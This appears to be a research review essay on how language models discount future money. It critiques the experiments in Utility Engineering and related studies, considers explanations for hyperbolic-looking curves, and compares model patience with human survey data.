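The user version is the most relevant to how people use assistants, but it is the hardest to compare with human experiments, in which people choose for themselves.

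#### Whether the model reasons first

A model told to reply with only a letter can't write out a calculation first. If it can write before choosing, it may calculate that getting $105 in a month instead of $100 now is a very high annual return, and choose to wait. Fish and colleagues asked for reasoning. Ross and colleagues also asked for a reason, but their format put it after the answer. Because a model generates text in order, the reason could not affect the choice. In one prompt, Mazyaki and colleagues told the model to think step by step without showing the steps, but a model without a separate hidden reasoning phase has nowhere else to write them.

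Reasoning models have an extra setting that controls how long they think before answering. Fish and colleagues left this at each developer's default, which was medium effort for OpenAI's reasoning models and no extended thinking for the newer Claude models. Any difference between two developers' models may therefore be partly due to their different settings.

Written reasoning helps with interpreting a model's choices. In one answer, Gemini 3 Pro Preview turned down $105 in a month partly because the payer might default and partly because keeping track of the payment was not worth the extra $5. Neither reason is a preference for earlier utility for its own sake, and an answer giving only the letter of the chosen option would not have shown either one.

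#### Which amounts bound the scale

No method can measure a discount rate outside the range its offers cover. Fish and colleagues offer a choice between $100 now and a larger amount later. Their highest offer for a one-year wait is $120, which corresponds to a continuously compounded rate of 18% a year. For a one-month wait it is $105, or 59% a year. Someone with the k of 0.013 a day that Kirby and colleagues estimated for their control group would want about $139 after a month and $574 after a year. That person would take the $100 every time, so researchers would learn only that the person's rate was above the range the grid can measure. The grid is a reasonable choice for models, whose rates Fish and colleagues mostly estimate in single digits, but it would need higher offers to compare models with people.

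Gaps between the amounts are a more serious problem because they can distort the shape of the curve. A model that discounts exponentially at 5% a year has true indifference points for $1,000 of about $1,004 after a month, $1,025 after six months and $1,051 after a year. If the researcher offers $1,000, $1,100, $1,200 and so on, the model refuses $1,000 and accepts $1,100 at all three delays, so the fitted M will be near $1,050 each time. That implies an annual rate of 59% from the one-month questions, 10% from the six-month questions and 5% from the one-year questions. The rate seems to fall steeply with delay, which makes the exponential model look hyperbolic.

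A grid avoids this problem if its steps are smallest near the indifference points for short delays. Fish and colleagues used steps of 10 cents on $100 at one month, 50 cents at six months and $1 at one and five years. *Utility Engineering* gives its lowest and highest multipliers, 0.5 and 30, but not the steps in between, so readers cannot tell whether the problem could affect its curves for the most patient models. An adaptive procedure would be better still, using a few widely spaced offers to locate the switch and then many more close to it.

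### Checks that a result needs

The most basic check is that choices move in the right direction. At a fixed delay, a model should choose the later payment more often as that payment grows. As the delay lengthens, the indifference point should not fall by more than sampling noise could explain. Ross and colleagues required that the value of a later payment fall steadily with delay, and that a model prefer some money later to no money now. Only three of their nine models passed. Four of the other six preferred $0 now to some positive sum later, so a k fitted to their choices would be meaningless.

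Fish and colleagues argue for two further scores, one for competence and one for consistency. Competence is the ability to do the task when it has a correct answer. To measure it, they added a sentence to the prompt saying that the user wanted decisions consistent with a given annual interest rate, continuously compounded. They tried every whole-number rate from 1% to 20%. At 10%, $100 now is worth the same as $110.52 in a year, so the model should choose $100 now over $109 or $110 in a year, but wait for $111 or $112. They tested four amounts close to the cutoff for each rate and delay, and the score is the share of correct choices.

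This test resembles the atemporal mirrors that Enke and colleagues gave people, because both use a task with a right answer to check whether the chooser can do the arithmetic. A high score makes it unlikely that the model's other choices are just failed calculations. But the model could still be using shortcuts, since it may compound interest only when the prompt supplies a rate. A closer equivalent of the mirror would involve no delay and would test whether the model compounds without being told to.

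The consistency score, called reliability, comes from the same comparison as the interest rate. It is 1 minus the average distance between the model's choice curve and the best-fitting step. In the invented 12-month example, the shares taking the later payment were 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 90%. A step at $1,300 differs from these by 10, 25, 50, 25 and 10 points, or 24 on average, so the reliability is 0.76. A model that answers at random scores about 0.5, not 0, so a score of 0.8 indicates less consistency than it seems to.

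The score also rises with the number of easy questions. If we add fifteen offers from $1,600 to $3,000 and the model accepts every one, the average miss falls to 6 points and the reliability becomes 0.94, although the model is as erratic as before around $1,300. Reliability scores are therefore comparable only between models that answered the same grid. Pooling several delays into one score also lowers the score of a model with a hyperbolic curve, because no single interest rate matches its answers at both short and long delays. Researchers should therefore measure consistency separately at each delay before fitting a curve.

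The two scores detect different faults. A model that always takes the immediate $100, regardless of the amounts, is perfectly consistent, and its answers match the step for a very high interest rate, so only the competence test reveals the problem. Conversely, in a separate task that traded a company's revenue against equal pay, Fish and colleagues found that three highly competent models made quite different trade-offs from one run to the next.

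Researchers should also set a rule for excluding models before they see the curves. Mazeika and colleagues excluded models that did not produce consistent discount curves, but they state no threshold. Less capable models tend to be less consistent, so these decisions mostly affect the small models in any comparison with large ones, and a few borderline cases could create or hide a trend. A rule could require, for example, a competence score of at least 0.9 and no drop in M of more than two standard errors between successive delays. Publishing the excluded models' curves as well would let readers see how much the rule affects the results.

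## What is the evidence that hyperbolic curves fit larger models better?

Almost all the evidence comes from one experiment, the temporal discounting test in *Utility Engineering*. Mazeika and colleagues offered models a choice between $1,000 now and another sum up to five years later, then compared the errors of the best-fitting exponential and hyperbolic curves.

Mazeika and colleagues' clearest result is for GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024. The best-fitting hyperbola runs close to GPT-4o's measured points across the five years, while the best-fitting exponential visibly misses them. To look for a trend across models, they also plotted the curves' errors for many models against the models' scores on MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge.

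### Two correlations

The paper appeared as a preprint in February 2025 and later that year at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference. In the conference version, Mazeika and colleagues report a correlation of −0.576 between a model's score on MMLU, a test of knowledge, and the error of its best-fitting hyperbola. Models with higher scores tend to have curves closer to a hyperbola, and MMLU scores account for about a third of the variation in the error (0.576² ≈ 0.33).

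They also write that exponential fits become less accurate as models grow, but their plot hardly supports this. The correlation between MMLU score and the exponential's error is 0.093, so MMLU score accounts for less than 1% of the variation in error, and the exponential fits about equally well at every score.

The paper lists 33 chat models used in most experiments, but does not state how many are in this plot. With all 33, the 95% confidence interval for the hyperbola's correlation would run from −0.77 to −0.29, and with 20 it would run from −0.81 to −0.18, so both intervals exclude zero. For the exponential, 33 models would give an interval from −0.26 to 0.42, so its error could be rising or falling. The real uncertainty is larger, because this calculation treats the models as independent. Fourteen of the 33 are Qwen models and nine are Llama models, and models from the same developer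 share much of their training.

Two separate correlations are also an indirect way to test the claim. Whether a hyperbola fits a given model better than an exponential depends on the difference between the two curves' errors, and a correlation doesn't measure the size of either error. The hyperbola's fit could improve steadily with MMLU and still be worse than the exponential's for every model, though it clearly isn't worse for GPT-4o. The paper does not report how many models the hyperbola fit better, or whether its margin over the exponential grows with MMLU, which would test the claim directly. Mazeika and colleagues have released code for their experiments, so somebody else could calculate it.

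The conference version moves the experiment to an appendix. Its main text changes the preprint's "considerable weight on future value" to "nontrivial weight on future outcomes", but the appendix keeps the stronger wording.

### What else could produce the trend

The plot that shows GPT-4o's curve is titled "Hyperbolic Discounting Emerges With Scale", but MMLU measures knowledge rather than scale. In the paper's ranking by MMLU, a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) is above a Llama 2 model with 13 billion. The Qwen model is newer, and its developer trained it on different text with different methods. A trend along the MMLU axis could therefore come from size, better training data or changes in post-training. It is more accurate to say that hyperbolas fit more knowledgeable models better.

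Even that may overstate how much the shape changes, because weaker models answer less consistently, and inconsistent answers raise the error of any curve. Suppose that every model has the same hyperbolic curve underneath, and that the best exponential misses each point on it by 0.05. Suppose also that random error in the measured values of D has a standard deviation of 0.05 in the weak models and 0.025 in the strong ones. The hyperbola's mean absolute error would then be about 0.040 in the weak models and 0.020 in the strong ones. The exponential's error would fall only from 0.058 to 0.050, because it comes mostly from having the wrong shape.

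That looks much like the published pattern, in which the hyperbola's error falls as MMLU scores rise and the exponential's stays roughly flat. In this scenario, the stronger models have only become more consistent, not more hyperbolic. Mazeika and colleagues find elsewhere in the paper that consistency rises with MMLU. They fitted a utility to each of 500 outcomes and tested how accurately these utilities predicted a model's other choices. That accuracy had a correlation of 0.756 with the model's MMLU score.

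The experiment cannot separate the two explanations because it doesn't measure how noisy each model's indifference points are. Asking every model the same questions again and comparing the two sets of estimates would measure that noise.

Mazeika and colleagues excluded models with inconsistent curves. These were probably weak models with large errors, so keeping them would more likely have strengthened the hyperbola's correlation than weakened it. But the exclusions limit the claim to models that discount in an orderly way.

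The questions also all concerned dollar rewards for the chooser, with a baseline of $1,000, so the result might not hold for $10, another currency, or an outcome such as lives saved. Mazeika and colleagues tested whether their findings held under translation, rewording and different option labels, but only for the utilities of the 500 outcomes, not for the discount curves.

The comparison also tested only hyperbolic and exponential curves. Consider a β-δ chooser with a β of 0.9 who discounts at 5% a year after the initial drop. If we measure her curve at 6, 12, 24 and 60 months, the best hyperbola misses it by 0.043 on average and the best exponential by 0.054. Both errors fall within the published plot's axis range of 0.02 to 0.08. The method would classify her as hyperbolic, although she and a true hyperbolic chooser differ greatly over long delays.

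The hyperbola follows the points for GPT-4o closely, so it seems to be a good description of the data, not just a better one than the exponential. The paper doesn't provide enough information to tell whether the hyperbola also describes the other models well.

### Why shape is hard to identify in patient models

Exponential and hyperbolic curves differ little when the discount rate is low. At 5% a year, a reward five years away keeps exp(−0.25), or 0.78, of its value under the exponential curve and 1/1.25, or 0.80, under the hyperbolic one. At 100% a year, the same reward keeps 0.007 of its value under the exponential curve and 0.17 under the hyperbolic one, about 25 times as much.

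These figures use the same rate for both curves, and refitting the exponential narrows the gap further. The table extends the earlier worked fit, shown in the 30% row, to other discount rates. As in that fit, the chooser's indifference points at 6, 12, 24 and 60 months lie exactly on a hyperbola.

| True hyperbolic k, per year | Best exponential r, per year | Value kept at 60 months, hyperbola | Value kept at 60 months, best exponential | Exponential's mean absolute error |
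|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.5% | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.003 |
| 10% | 8.1% | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.009 |
| 30% | 23.5% | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.033 |
| 100% | 69% | 0.17 | 0.03 | 0.065 |

At 5% a year, the wrong curve has an average error of 0.003, well below the standard error of about 0.014 that sampling noise alone gave a single estimate of D in the previous section's worked example. The two-year indifference point is $1,093 under the best exponential and $1,100 under the hyperbola. A grid of offers in $50 or $100 steps could not detect that $7 difference.

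High discount rates cause a different problem. The largest later payment in *Utility Engineering* was 30 times the immediate one. An exponential discounter with a rate above 68% a year would choose $1,000 now over $30,000 in five years, because exp(0.68 × 5) is about 30, so the experiment could not measure an indifference point at 60 months. A hyperbolic discounter reaches that limit only when k is above 580% a year. The design can therefore trace a steep discounter's complete five-year curve if the curve is hyperbolic, but often not if it is exponential. Mazeika and colleagues do not explain how they treated missing indifference points. If they counted them as inconsistent and excluded the model, they would have removed some of the exponential curves the method was meant to find.

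The experiment can fairly compare the two shapes at discount rates between these extremes, roughly 10% to 68% a year. GPT-4o's rate must have been in that range or above it, or its curve must have dropped sharply at the shortest delays, like the β-δ chooser's. If GPT-4o had simply discounted at 5% a year, its two fitted curves would have been within 0.006 of each other at every measured delay, and the exponential would not have looked like a poor fit. So the plot that best supports a hyperbolic shape is also evidence that GPT-4o was not especially patient in this test.

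Greater patience in the models with high MMLU scores is unlikely to explain the trend on its own. Both curves fit a nearly flat line well, so if these models had been much more patient than the rest, the exponential's error should have fallen along with the hyperbola's, but it did not.

A repeat of the five-year test on current models would probably be inconclusive. Fish and colleagues estimate single-digit annual discount rates for most of the models in *EconEvals*, and at rates that low the two curves are nearly the same over five years. Longer delays make them easier to tell apart. If a hyperbola with a k of 5% a year and an exponential agree at five years, then at 50 years the hyperbolic chooser wants $3,500 in place of $1,000 now, and the exponential chooser wants about $9,300. Ross and colleagues used delays that long in 2024, but they fitted only the hyperbola.

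### Testing for preference reversals

Researchers can test for preference reversals without fitting a curve, by offering a model the same pair of rewards at two distances in time. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2024) included such a test, called "hyperbolic discounting", along with tests for 29 other biases, and ran it on 20 models from eight developers. Newer models have since replaced all 20, but eleven of them are also listed in *Utility Engineering*, so the two results are worth comparing.

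Each test started as a pair of templates. GPT-4o filled in the details from 200 business situations, with five versions per situation, giving 1,000 tests for each bias. A model answered the two halves separately and could reason before choosing a point on a scale. The score is usually the difference between the two answers divided by the larger one, so it lies between −1 and 1. In the discounting test, a positive score means the model leaned more towards the sooner reward when that reward was close. Random answers gave a score of zero.

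The 20 models averaged about 0.25. (The paper prints 0.24, which seems to include the random baseline.) The score measures how much a preference weakens or strengthens, not how often it reverses, so a model can score well above zero without ever switching. On a scale from 1 to 7, a move from 4 to 3 scores 0.25, and a move from 7 to 5 scores 0.29, even though 7 and 5 favour the same option.

These are the scores of the eleven shared models, in the order of their MMLU scores in *Utility Engineering*, from lowest to highest:

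| Model | Hyperbolic discounting score |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.00 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.14 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.11 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.39 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.35 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.18 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.03 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.41 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.38 |
| GPT-4o | 0.22 |

The scores tend to rise with MMLU, as Mazeika and colleagues would predict. The rank correlation is 0.56, but with eleven models it would have to be about 0.62 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The correlation also depends partly on Llama 3.2 1B, which scored zero. That score is weak evidence that the model discounts consistently, because it failed to choose any option in a third of all the bias tests. Without this model, the correlation falls to 0.42.

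Results are more mixed when comparing models from the same series. The score rises from 0.11 to 0.41 between the 8-billion and 70-billion versions of Llama 3.1, and from 0.03 for GPT-4o mini to 0.22 for GPT-4o. But it falls by about half from the smaller to the larger Gemma 2 model, from 0.29 for Gemini 1.5 Flash to 0.15 for Gemini 1.5 Pro, and from 0.26 to 0.02 between the two WizardLM-2 models. Mistral's small and large models have almost the same score. Phi-3.5, a small Microsoft model, has the highest score, 0.80. Across all 30 biases together, Malberg and colleagues saw no clear relationship between bias and either model size or general capability.

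GPT-4o's result is the hardest to reconcile with the idea that a well-fitting hyperbola predicts reversals. *Utility Engineering* uses GPT-4o's curve as its main example, yet the model's reversal score is slightly below average. The two findings don't contradict each other. Malberg and colleagues gave every model the same tests without first measuring its discount rate, so the offers may not have suited GPT-4o's rate. Mazeika and colleagues also asked the model for its own preference, answered with a single letter, while Malberg and colleagues had it act as a manager and let it reason first.

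Glautier and colleagues tailored the offers to each person in their human study and still found very few of the predicted reversals. Nobody seems to have published an equivalent study of language models, which would fit a model's curve, calculate which pairs of offers should produce a reversal, and then ask the model about those pairs. This would be a much stronger test than either experiment, because the hyperbola would have to predict new choices rather than fit existing ones.

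### Later models

There appears to be no published replication of the result about curve shape on models released in 2025 or 2026, and no detailed published criticism of the discounting experiment. Critics of *Utility Engineering* have mostly discussed its claims about the relative value models place on different people's lives.

The closest thing to support comes from Fish and colleagues, who found that the interest rates implied by newer models' choices tend to be highest at a delay of one month. But both hyperbolic curves and the β-δ model predict rates that fall as the delay grows, and the study did not compare fitted curves.

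Other recent work measures how steep the curve is but assumes its shape. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) tested two Qwen3 models, a Gemini model and a Claude model with the 27-question Monetary Choice Questionnaire. Three of the four had a discount rate (k) of 0.0016 a day. At that rate, a hyperbolic and an exponential curve that agree at six months differ by at most about 65 cents on an $85 reward before then. The questionnaire uses whole-dollar amounts, so it could not be used to distinguish the two curves even with a different scoring formula.

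Some newer models' choices do not follow an orderly curve that could be classified as hyperbolic or exponential. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) had models choose between a later reward of about $25, $55 or $85 and a smaller immediate one, with 14 immediate amounts for each later reward. It then fitted a surface to show how the probability of waiting depends on the delay and the premium for waiting. That probability should rise with the premium and fall with the delay. For most of the models, including several that write out their reasoning before answering, the surface did not have this shape.

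At least some of these were small open models, with 4 or 7 billion parameters, so the result does not contradict a trend among stronger ones. But it does show that recent models with a reasoning phase can still make disorderly choices. *Utility Engineering* would have excluded models like these under its rule before comparing the two curves.

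## Why might a more capable model's curve come out hyperbolic?

No published experiment has settled why a curve like GPT-4o's bends like a hyperbola, or why the hyperbola's fitting error falls as models' MMLU scores rise. Some possible explanations cover only one of these findings.

### More consistent answers

As the previous section showed, random error in the weaker models' answers could produce the trend even if every model had the same underlying hyperbolic curve. In the survey of 500 outcomes, Mazeika and colleagues found further evidence that stronger models are more consistent. They looked for cycles, such as a model preferring a kayak to a horse, a horse to a parrot, and a parrot to a kayak. Cycles became much rarer as MMLU scores rose, and for the largest models, three randomly chosen outcomes had a less than 1% chance of forming a cycle.

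Consistency can't explain why the curve is hyperbolic, though, because a perfectly consistent model could also discount exponentially. Even if consistency explains the trend, something else must make the underlying curve hyperbolic.

A researcher could test whether noise explains the trend by asking the weak models many more times. Random error in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of answers, so going from ten answers to a thousand cuts it to a tenth. If the hyperbola then fits the weak models as well as the strong ones, noise alone produced the trend. If a weak model's curve stays irregular, the cause is systematic rather than random. The disorderly choices in *Sparks of Rationality* might have either cause.

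### Difficulty with the calculation

Enke and colleagues showed that people produce a hyperbolic pattern when they struggle to value a delayed payment and respond too little to the length of the delay. The same could happen to a model that must reply with a single letter.

If calculation errors make the curves hyperbolic, more capable models should have less hyperbolic curves because they calculate better, but the trend is the opposite. Errors could explain the trend only if curves become more hyperbolic and then less so as capability increases. Weak models would be too erratic to fit any curve, middling ones would make the same systematic errors as people, and strong ones would calculate correctly. Most of the models in *Utility Engineering* would then have to be in the range where curves are still becoming more hyperbolic, and nobody has shown that they are.

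A chooser might also skip the calculation. Rubinstein (2003), in *“Economics and Psychology”?*, argues that the kind of evidence that refutes exponential discounting can just as easily refute hyperbolic discounting, and that a rule based on similarity explains people's choices better. For example, someone comparing $100 in twelve months with $120 in thirteen may treat the dates as similar and choose by the amounts. If the choice is between $100 today and $120 in a month, the dates no longer seem similar, so the amounts alone may not decide it.

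The atemporal mirrors that Enke and colleagues gave people would be a good test for models. A researcher would offer the model a choice between $1,000 and a larger sum "shrunk by 2%" a given number of times, with whichever it chose paid immediately. If the model undervalues sums shrunk a few times and overvalues sums shrunk many times, as people do, then difficulty with the calculation could explain its hyperbolic answers about delays. If it values the shrunken sums correctly but still discounts delays hyperbolically, the hyperbolic curve has another cause.

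### Copying people, or copying textbooks

Language models learn from human-written text, which includes both people's decisions about money and academic accounts of those decisions. A model could reproduce the choices or apply the textbook description of them, and a more capable model would do either better. MMLU includes questions on psychology and economics, so a model that does well on it is more likely to have learned that people discount hyperbolically.

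Some models' explanations of their own answers fit this account. Mazyaki and colleagues asked several models about their switching points on the eight-question price list, which offers a choice between 20 cents in four weeks and a shrinking sum in one week. DeepSeek switched at the seventh question, where the sooner sum was 14 cents. When asked how it knew this, it cited David Laibson's research, wrote that people are "hyperbolic discounters", and described its answer as a simulation of a likely human response. On another run it switched at the fifth question and said that both answers were typical of people. Switching at the seventh question implies a k of about 0.02 a day, and switching at the fifth implies about 0.01. Kirby and colleagues' estimate for their control group, 0.013, lies between the two. Qwen3 also mentioned hyperbolic discounting and wrote that it had simulated a plausible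 human decision.

These explanations show that models connect such questions with the research on people, as they would have to do to imitate the textbook, but not that this connection produced the choices. The list has only one time gap, three weeks, so DeepSeek's answer fits an exponential curve as well as a hyperbolic one, whatever it wrote afterwards. DeepSeek also described the step from 14 to 20 cents as an increase of about 30%, and gave this as the threshold it had calculated, but the increase is 43%.

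Mazeika and colleagues found that models' preferences across 500 outcomes become more alike as MMLU scores rise, and they suspect that overlapping training text is the cause. If discount curves converge for the same reason, they would most obviously converge on the hyperbolic pattern in human choices. This support is indirect, because the finding doesn't cover discounting. Models trained on similar text could equally all learn to apply a constant discount rate, which would make their curves exponential.

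A model that imitates people's choices should discount small sums more steeply than large ones, and gains more steeply than payments, as people usually do. A model that instead applies the textbook formula 1/(1 + kt), with the same k for every question, would show neither pattern. To isolate the influence of textbook descriptions, a researcher could train an open model further on invented articles reporting that people discount exponentially, then measure its curve again. A shift towards the exponential would be strong evidence that what the model has read about discounting affects its choices.

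### Simple interest

The very simple rule of asking for a fixed extra amount per month of delay also produces a hyperbola. A chooser who always wants an extra $25 for each month she postpones receiving $1,000 fits the curve D = 1/(1 + kt) exactly, because the indifference point M is 1/D, which equals 1 + kt. Story, Moutoussis and Dolan (2016), in *A Computational Analysis of Aberrant Delay Discounting in Psychiatric Disorders*, derive the hyperbola from simple interest in this way, and the exponential from compound interest.

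Someone following the $25 rule needs no particular concern for the distant future and only has to multiply $25 by the number of months. A model that answers with one letter may be able to multiply 25 by 60 but not to compound a rate over 60 months. That would also explain the trend, if weaker models can't do either calculation reliably and more capable ones can do the multiplication.

One of the models that Mazyaki and colleagues questioned did use simple interest. It calculated that 20 cents is 11.1% more than 18 cents, then divided that by three weeks to get 3.7% a week, whereas compounding gives 3.6%. Another model wrote down the compound formula but discounted a payment four weeks away for only three weeks. Both models did these calculations after choosing, so the calculations, like DeepSeek's story about Laibson, are doubtful evidence of what caused the choice.

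Training on arithmetic, without any human text, can also give a network representations that help predict human choices. *Language Models Trained to do Arithmetic Predict Human Risky and Intertemporal Choice* (2024) describes a small model trained on arithmetic problems. The researchers fitted a regression from the model's internal representations of choice problems to 90% of a set of human choices, then used it to predict the rest. Because the regression was fitted to human choices, its predictions don't show what the arithmetic model itself would choose. The result does mean that a resemblance to human choices is weak evidence of imitation, since the quantities that help predict those choices are partly the results of arithmetic.

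A related rule would fit neither family of curve. Suppose a model requires 5% extra for any wait, to make up for the nuisance of waiting, and another 1% for each month. Its curve drops abruptly at the start and then follows a line in M. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* allows for such cases, noting that other classes of function may describe AI agents better than the ones researchers use for people.

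Story and colleagues also derive the hyperbola for an animal that maximises its food per unit of time. Here k is one divided by the short delay before even an "immediate" meal. This works for a pigeon choosing between delays of a few seconds, but for a person with a k of 0.025 a month, it would mean that "immediate" money takes 40 months to arrive.

A researcher could test whether a model compounds without being told to by offering it a choice between $3,500 and "$1,000 grown by 2.5% sixty times", both paid immediately. The second option is worth about $4,400 with compounding and $2,500 with simple interest, so a model that takes the $3,500 is probably not compounding. A second test would let the model reason before it chooses. If simple interest is only a shortcut, capable models should stop using it when they can work through the calculation, and their curves should become exponential.

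### Doubt about whether the money will arrive

If a promised payment has a constant risk λ of falling through per unit of time (its hazard rate), the chance that the promise still holds after time t is exp(−λt). A chooser who cares only about the expected payment therefore discounts exponentially at rate λ.

Sozou (1998), in *On hyperbolic discounting and uncertain hazard rates*, considered a chooser who doesn't know λ. Let her beliefs about it follow an exponential distribution with mean k, which makes low hazard rates more likely than high ones: f(λ) = (1/k)exp(−λ/k). The chance that she gets the payment is the average of exp(−λt) over this distribution:

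D(t) = ∫ (1/k) exp(−λ/k) exp(−λt) dλ, for λ from 0 to infinity

= (1/k) ∫ exp(−λ(1/k + t)) dλ

= (1/k)/(1/k + t)

= 1/(1 + kt)

This is exactly the hyperbola. The curve flattens because a promise that has held for a long time is probably one of the safe ones. A promise that has survived to time t has an average hazard rate of k/(1 + kt), which is also the hyperbola's proportional rate of decline. Other beliefs about λ give other curves.

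According to *A hyperbolic decay of subjective probability of obtaining delayed rewards*, the probability that people assign to receiving a delayed reward falls roughly hyperbolically with the delay. Story and colleagues add that people whose estimates fall faster also discount more steeply.

There is very little evidence that doubt about receiving the later reward makes language models' curves hyperbolic. Gemini 3 Pro Preview mentioned the risk of default when it turned down $105 in a month, but a single remark doesn't show that such doubt affects the shape of a curve. The prompt in *Utility Engineering* also gives less reason for doubt than a promise would, because it describes each option as a state of the world.

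The explanation is easy to test. Cavatorta and Groom (2019) separate discounting caused by doubt about a promise from pure time preference, which would remain even if everyone agreed that the payment was guaranteed. A researcher could tell the model that the payment is guaranteed and measure how much less it discounts. The researcher could also state a known risk, such as a 2% chance each month that the payer goes bankrupt. If the explanation is right, the curve should then be exponential, because the hazard rate is known. A third test would be to ask the model how likely each payment is to arrive and compare those probabilities with its values of D.

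#### Dasgupta and Maskin's objection

Dasgupta and Maskin (2005), in *Uncertainty and Hyperbolic Discounting*, point out that researchers use "hyperbolic discounting" for two things. One is when someone considering two pairs of rewards on the same day is more patient about the distant pair than the near one. The other is when someone changes their mind about a single pair as it comes closer, as people do when they put money aside for Christmas in January and spend it in the summer. Sozou's model produces the first pattern but not the second.

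Suppose k is again 0.25 a month, but now comes from doubt about whether the payment will arrive. The chooser plans to take $120 in thirteen months over $100 in twelve. A year later the promise still holds, so she lowers her estimate of the hazard rate from 25% a month to 6.25%. The $120 due in a month is now worth 120/1.0625, or about $113, and she waits for it as planned. The ratio of the two values is the same as on the first day, so strictly she is exactly as resolved as she was, although Dasgupta and Maskin describe such a person as growing more resolved.

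Their own explanation is based on uncertainty about when a reward will come. Suppose a blackbird can watch either a raspberry bush, whose berries are worth 100 and should ripen in ten days, or a blackberry bush, whose berries are worth 125 and should ripen in twenty. Crows raid the bushes at a hazard rate of 5% a day, and each bush has a 4% chance of ripening on any given day before its expected date. At the start, the blackberries have an expected value of 72 and the raspberries 68, so the bird watches the blackberries. If neither bush ripens before the tenth day, the raspberries are then worth 100 and the blackberries 91, so the bird should switch. The chance of ripening early had added more value to the blackberries because they are the bigger meal, and after ten days much of that chance is gone.

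In this setting, the bird does better by changing its mind. Dasgupta and Maskin suggest that evolution gave animals and people urges suited to such conditions, and that these urges lead to inconsistent choices in experiments where rewards never come early.

Mazeika and colleagues cite this paper for the claim that people discount hyperbolically, but its mechanism can't operate directly in their test. The payments have fixed dates and the model doesn't wait for them, so it can't learn from uneventful days. The urges could affect a model only through the behaviour of people who have them, so this is a version of the imitation explanation.

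### Blending people with different rates

The integral above can also describe a population. If λ is each person's own constant discount rate, and rates across the population follow the same distribution, the population's average D is 1/(1 + kt) even though every member discounts exponentially. *Temporal-Difference Reinforcement Learning with Distributed Representations* demonstrates this with a simulated learner made of 200 small agents, each with its own constant rate. With a uniform spread of discount factors, the learner's overall discount curve was almost perfectly hyperbolic. Skewing the spread towards fast or slow discounting changed the curve.

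A language model has learned from the writing of millions of people, so it might behave like such a blend. But the blend has to happen in the right place. Imagine three people who discount at 1%, 5% and 20% a month. This table shows the later sum that matches $1,000 now if a chooser averages their three values of D, and if each answer comes from one of them at random:

| Delay | Average of the three values | One person per answer |
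|---|---|---|
| 12 months | $1,965 | $1,822 |
| 60 months | $5,012 | $20,086 |

Averaging people's values gives a discount rate that falls from 5.6% a month to 2.7% as the delay grows, which looks hyperbolic. If each answer instead comes from one person drawn at random, the rate is 5% a month at every delay. This is because the indifference point is the amount at which half the answers favour waiting, which is the same as the indifference point of the middle person, who discounts at a constant 5%.

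A model that answered as a different person each time would therefore produce an exponential curve under the method in *Utility Engineering*, apart from any distortion from the logistic fit. Blending explains a hyperbolic curve only if the model combines many people's valuations within a single answer. A researcher could test this by having the model play one narrowly described person at a time. If each character's curve is exponential and only the unprompted model's is hyperbolic, blending is the likely cause.

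### Moving both payments, and moving the day

Two extra questions would separate several of these explanations at once. Suppose a model wants $1,300 in twelve months in place of $1,000 now, and its curve is a hyperbola with a k of 0.025 a month. The researcher then asks how much it would want in 24 months in place of $1,000 in twelve. Finally, the researcher writes a prompt set a year later, in which the promise still holds and the $1,000 is available immediately. The explanations predict different answers:

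| Source of the hyperbola | Now or 12 months | 12 or 24 months | Same pair, a year later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperbolic formula, or an average over people | $1,300 | $1,231 | $1,300 |
| Doubt about payment | $1,300 | $1,231 | $1,231 |
| Simple interest on the gap between payments | $1,300 | $1,300 | $1,300 |

The $1,231 is the hyperbola's indifference point at 24 months, $1,600, divided by 1.3. A model that adds $25 for each month between the two payments ignores when the gap begins, so its answer stays at $1,300. Errors in valuing the gap would give much the same result, and the mirror task would be needed to tell them from deliberate simple interest. A model that imitates people's choices should give an answer between $1,231 and $1,300, since Enke and colleagues found that moving both payments back makes people only slightly more patient. The hyperbolic and simple-interest predictions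 are $69 apart, so offers in steps of $10 would be fine enough to distinguish them.

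## Do models discount the future more or less steeply than people?

Studies found that models from 2023 and early 2024 discount the future more steeply than people do. Most results for newer models show them discounting much less steeply than people. GPT-5, choosing for a user, will wait a year for about 5% more money, while the typical respondent in a survey of 53 countries asked for at least double. But researchers changed their questions as well as their models, and one recent paper got opposite results from the same two models by asking in two different ways.

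### The first studies

Goli and Singh (2023), in *Can LLMs Capture Human Preferences?*, tested whether models could stand in for people in surveys. They asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, in several languages, to choose between a smaller reward soon and a larger one later. Both models were less patient than the people they were compared with.

GPT-3.5's preference for the earlier reward was lexicographic, meaning that it chose by timing and used the amounts only to break ties. No discount rate k fits this pattern, because however high k is, some later sum is large enough to be worth the wait, and GPT-3.5 never waited. It is doubtful that this is impatience, since a model that ignored the amounts could give the same answers. GPT-4's preference was not lexicographic, but it was still less patient than people.

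In 2024, Ross and colleagues also reported, with better controls, that models discounted the future more steeply than people. They followed the design of a 1991 experiment on people by Howard Rachlin and colleagues, and compared the models' fitted parameters with those from classic human studies. The finding held for all the models they compared, but these were only the three that had passed the competence test, and two of them, GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, are closely related models from one company.

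Ross and colleagues also judge the models to be far from rational about time, though they concede that there is no agreed rational discount rate and that a sensible one depends on interest rates. This matters for the later studies, where the models' answers imply discount rates that look a lot like interest rates.

### Double the money, or 5% more

In *Artificial Finance*, Erdem and Ashok (2025) asked seven models, including GPT-4o, o1, o3-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek R1, how much money in one year would be as attractive as $100 now, and how much in ten years. These open-ended questions came from an international survey already conducted in 53 countries. They put the questions to each model 100 times, in a new session each time, and took the median answer, as they did for each country.

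These are the medians of those medians, with the continuously compounded annual rates that they imply:

| | Wanted in one year | Wanted in ten years | Annual rate, one year | Annual rate, ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven models | $105 | $259 | 4.9% | 9.5% |
| Countries and models together | $200 | $1,000 | 69% | 23% |

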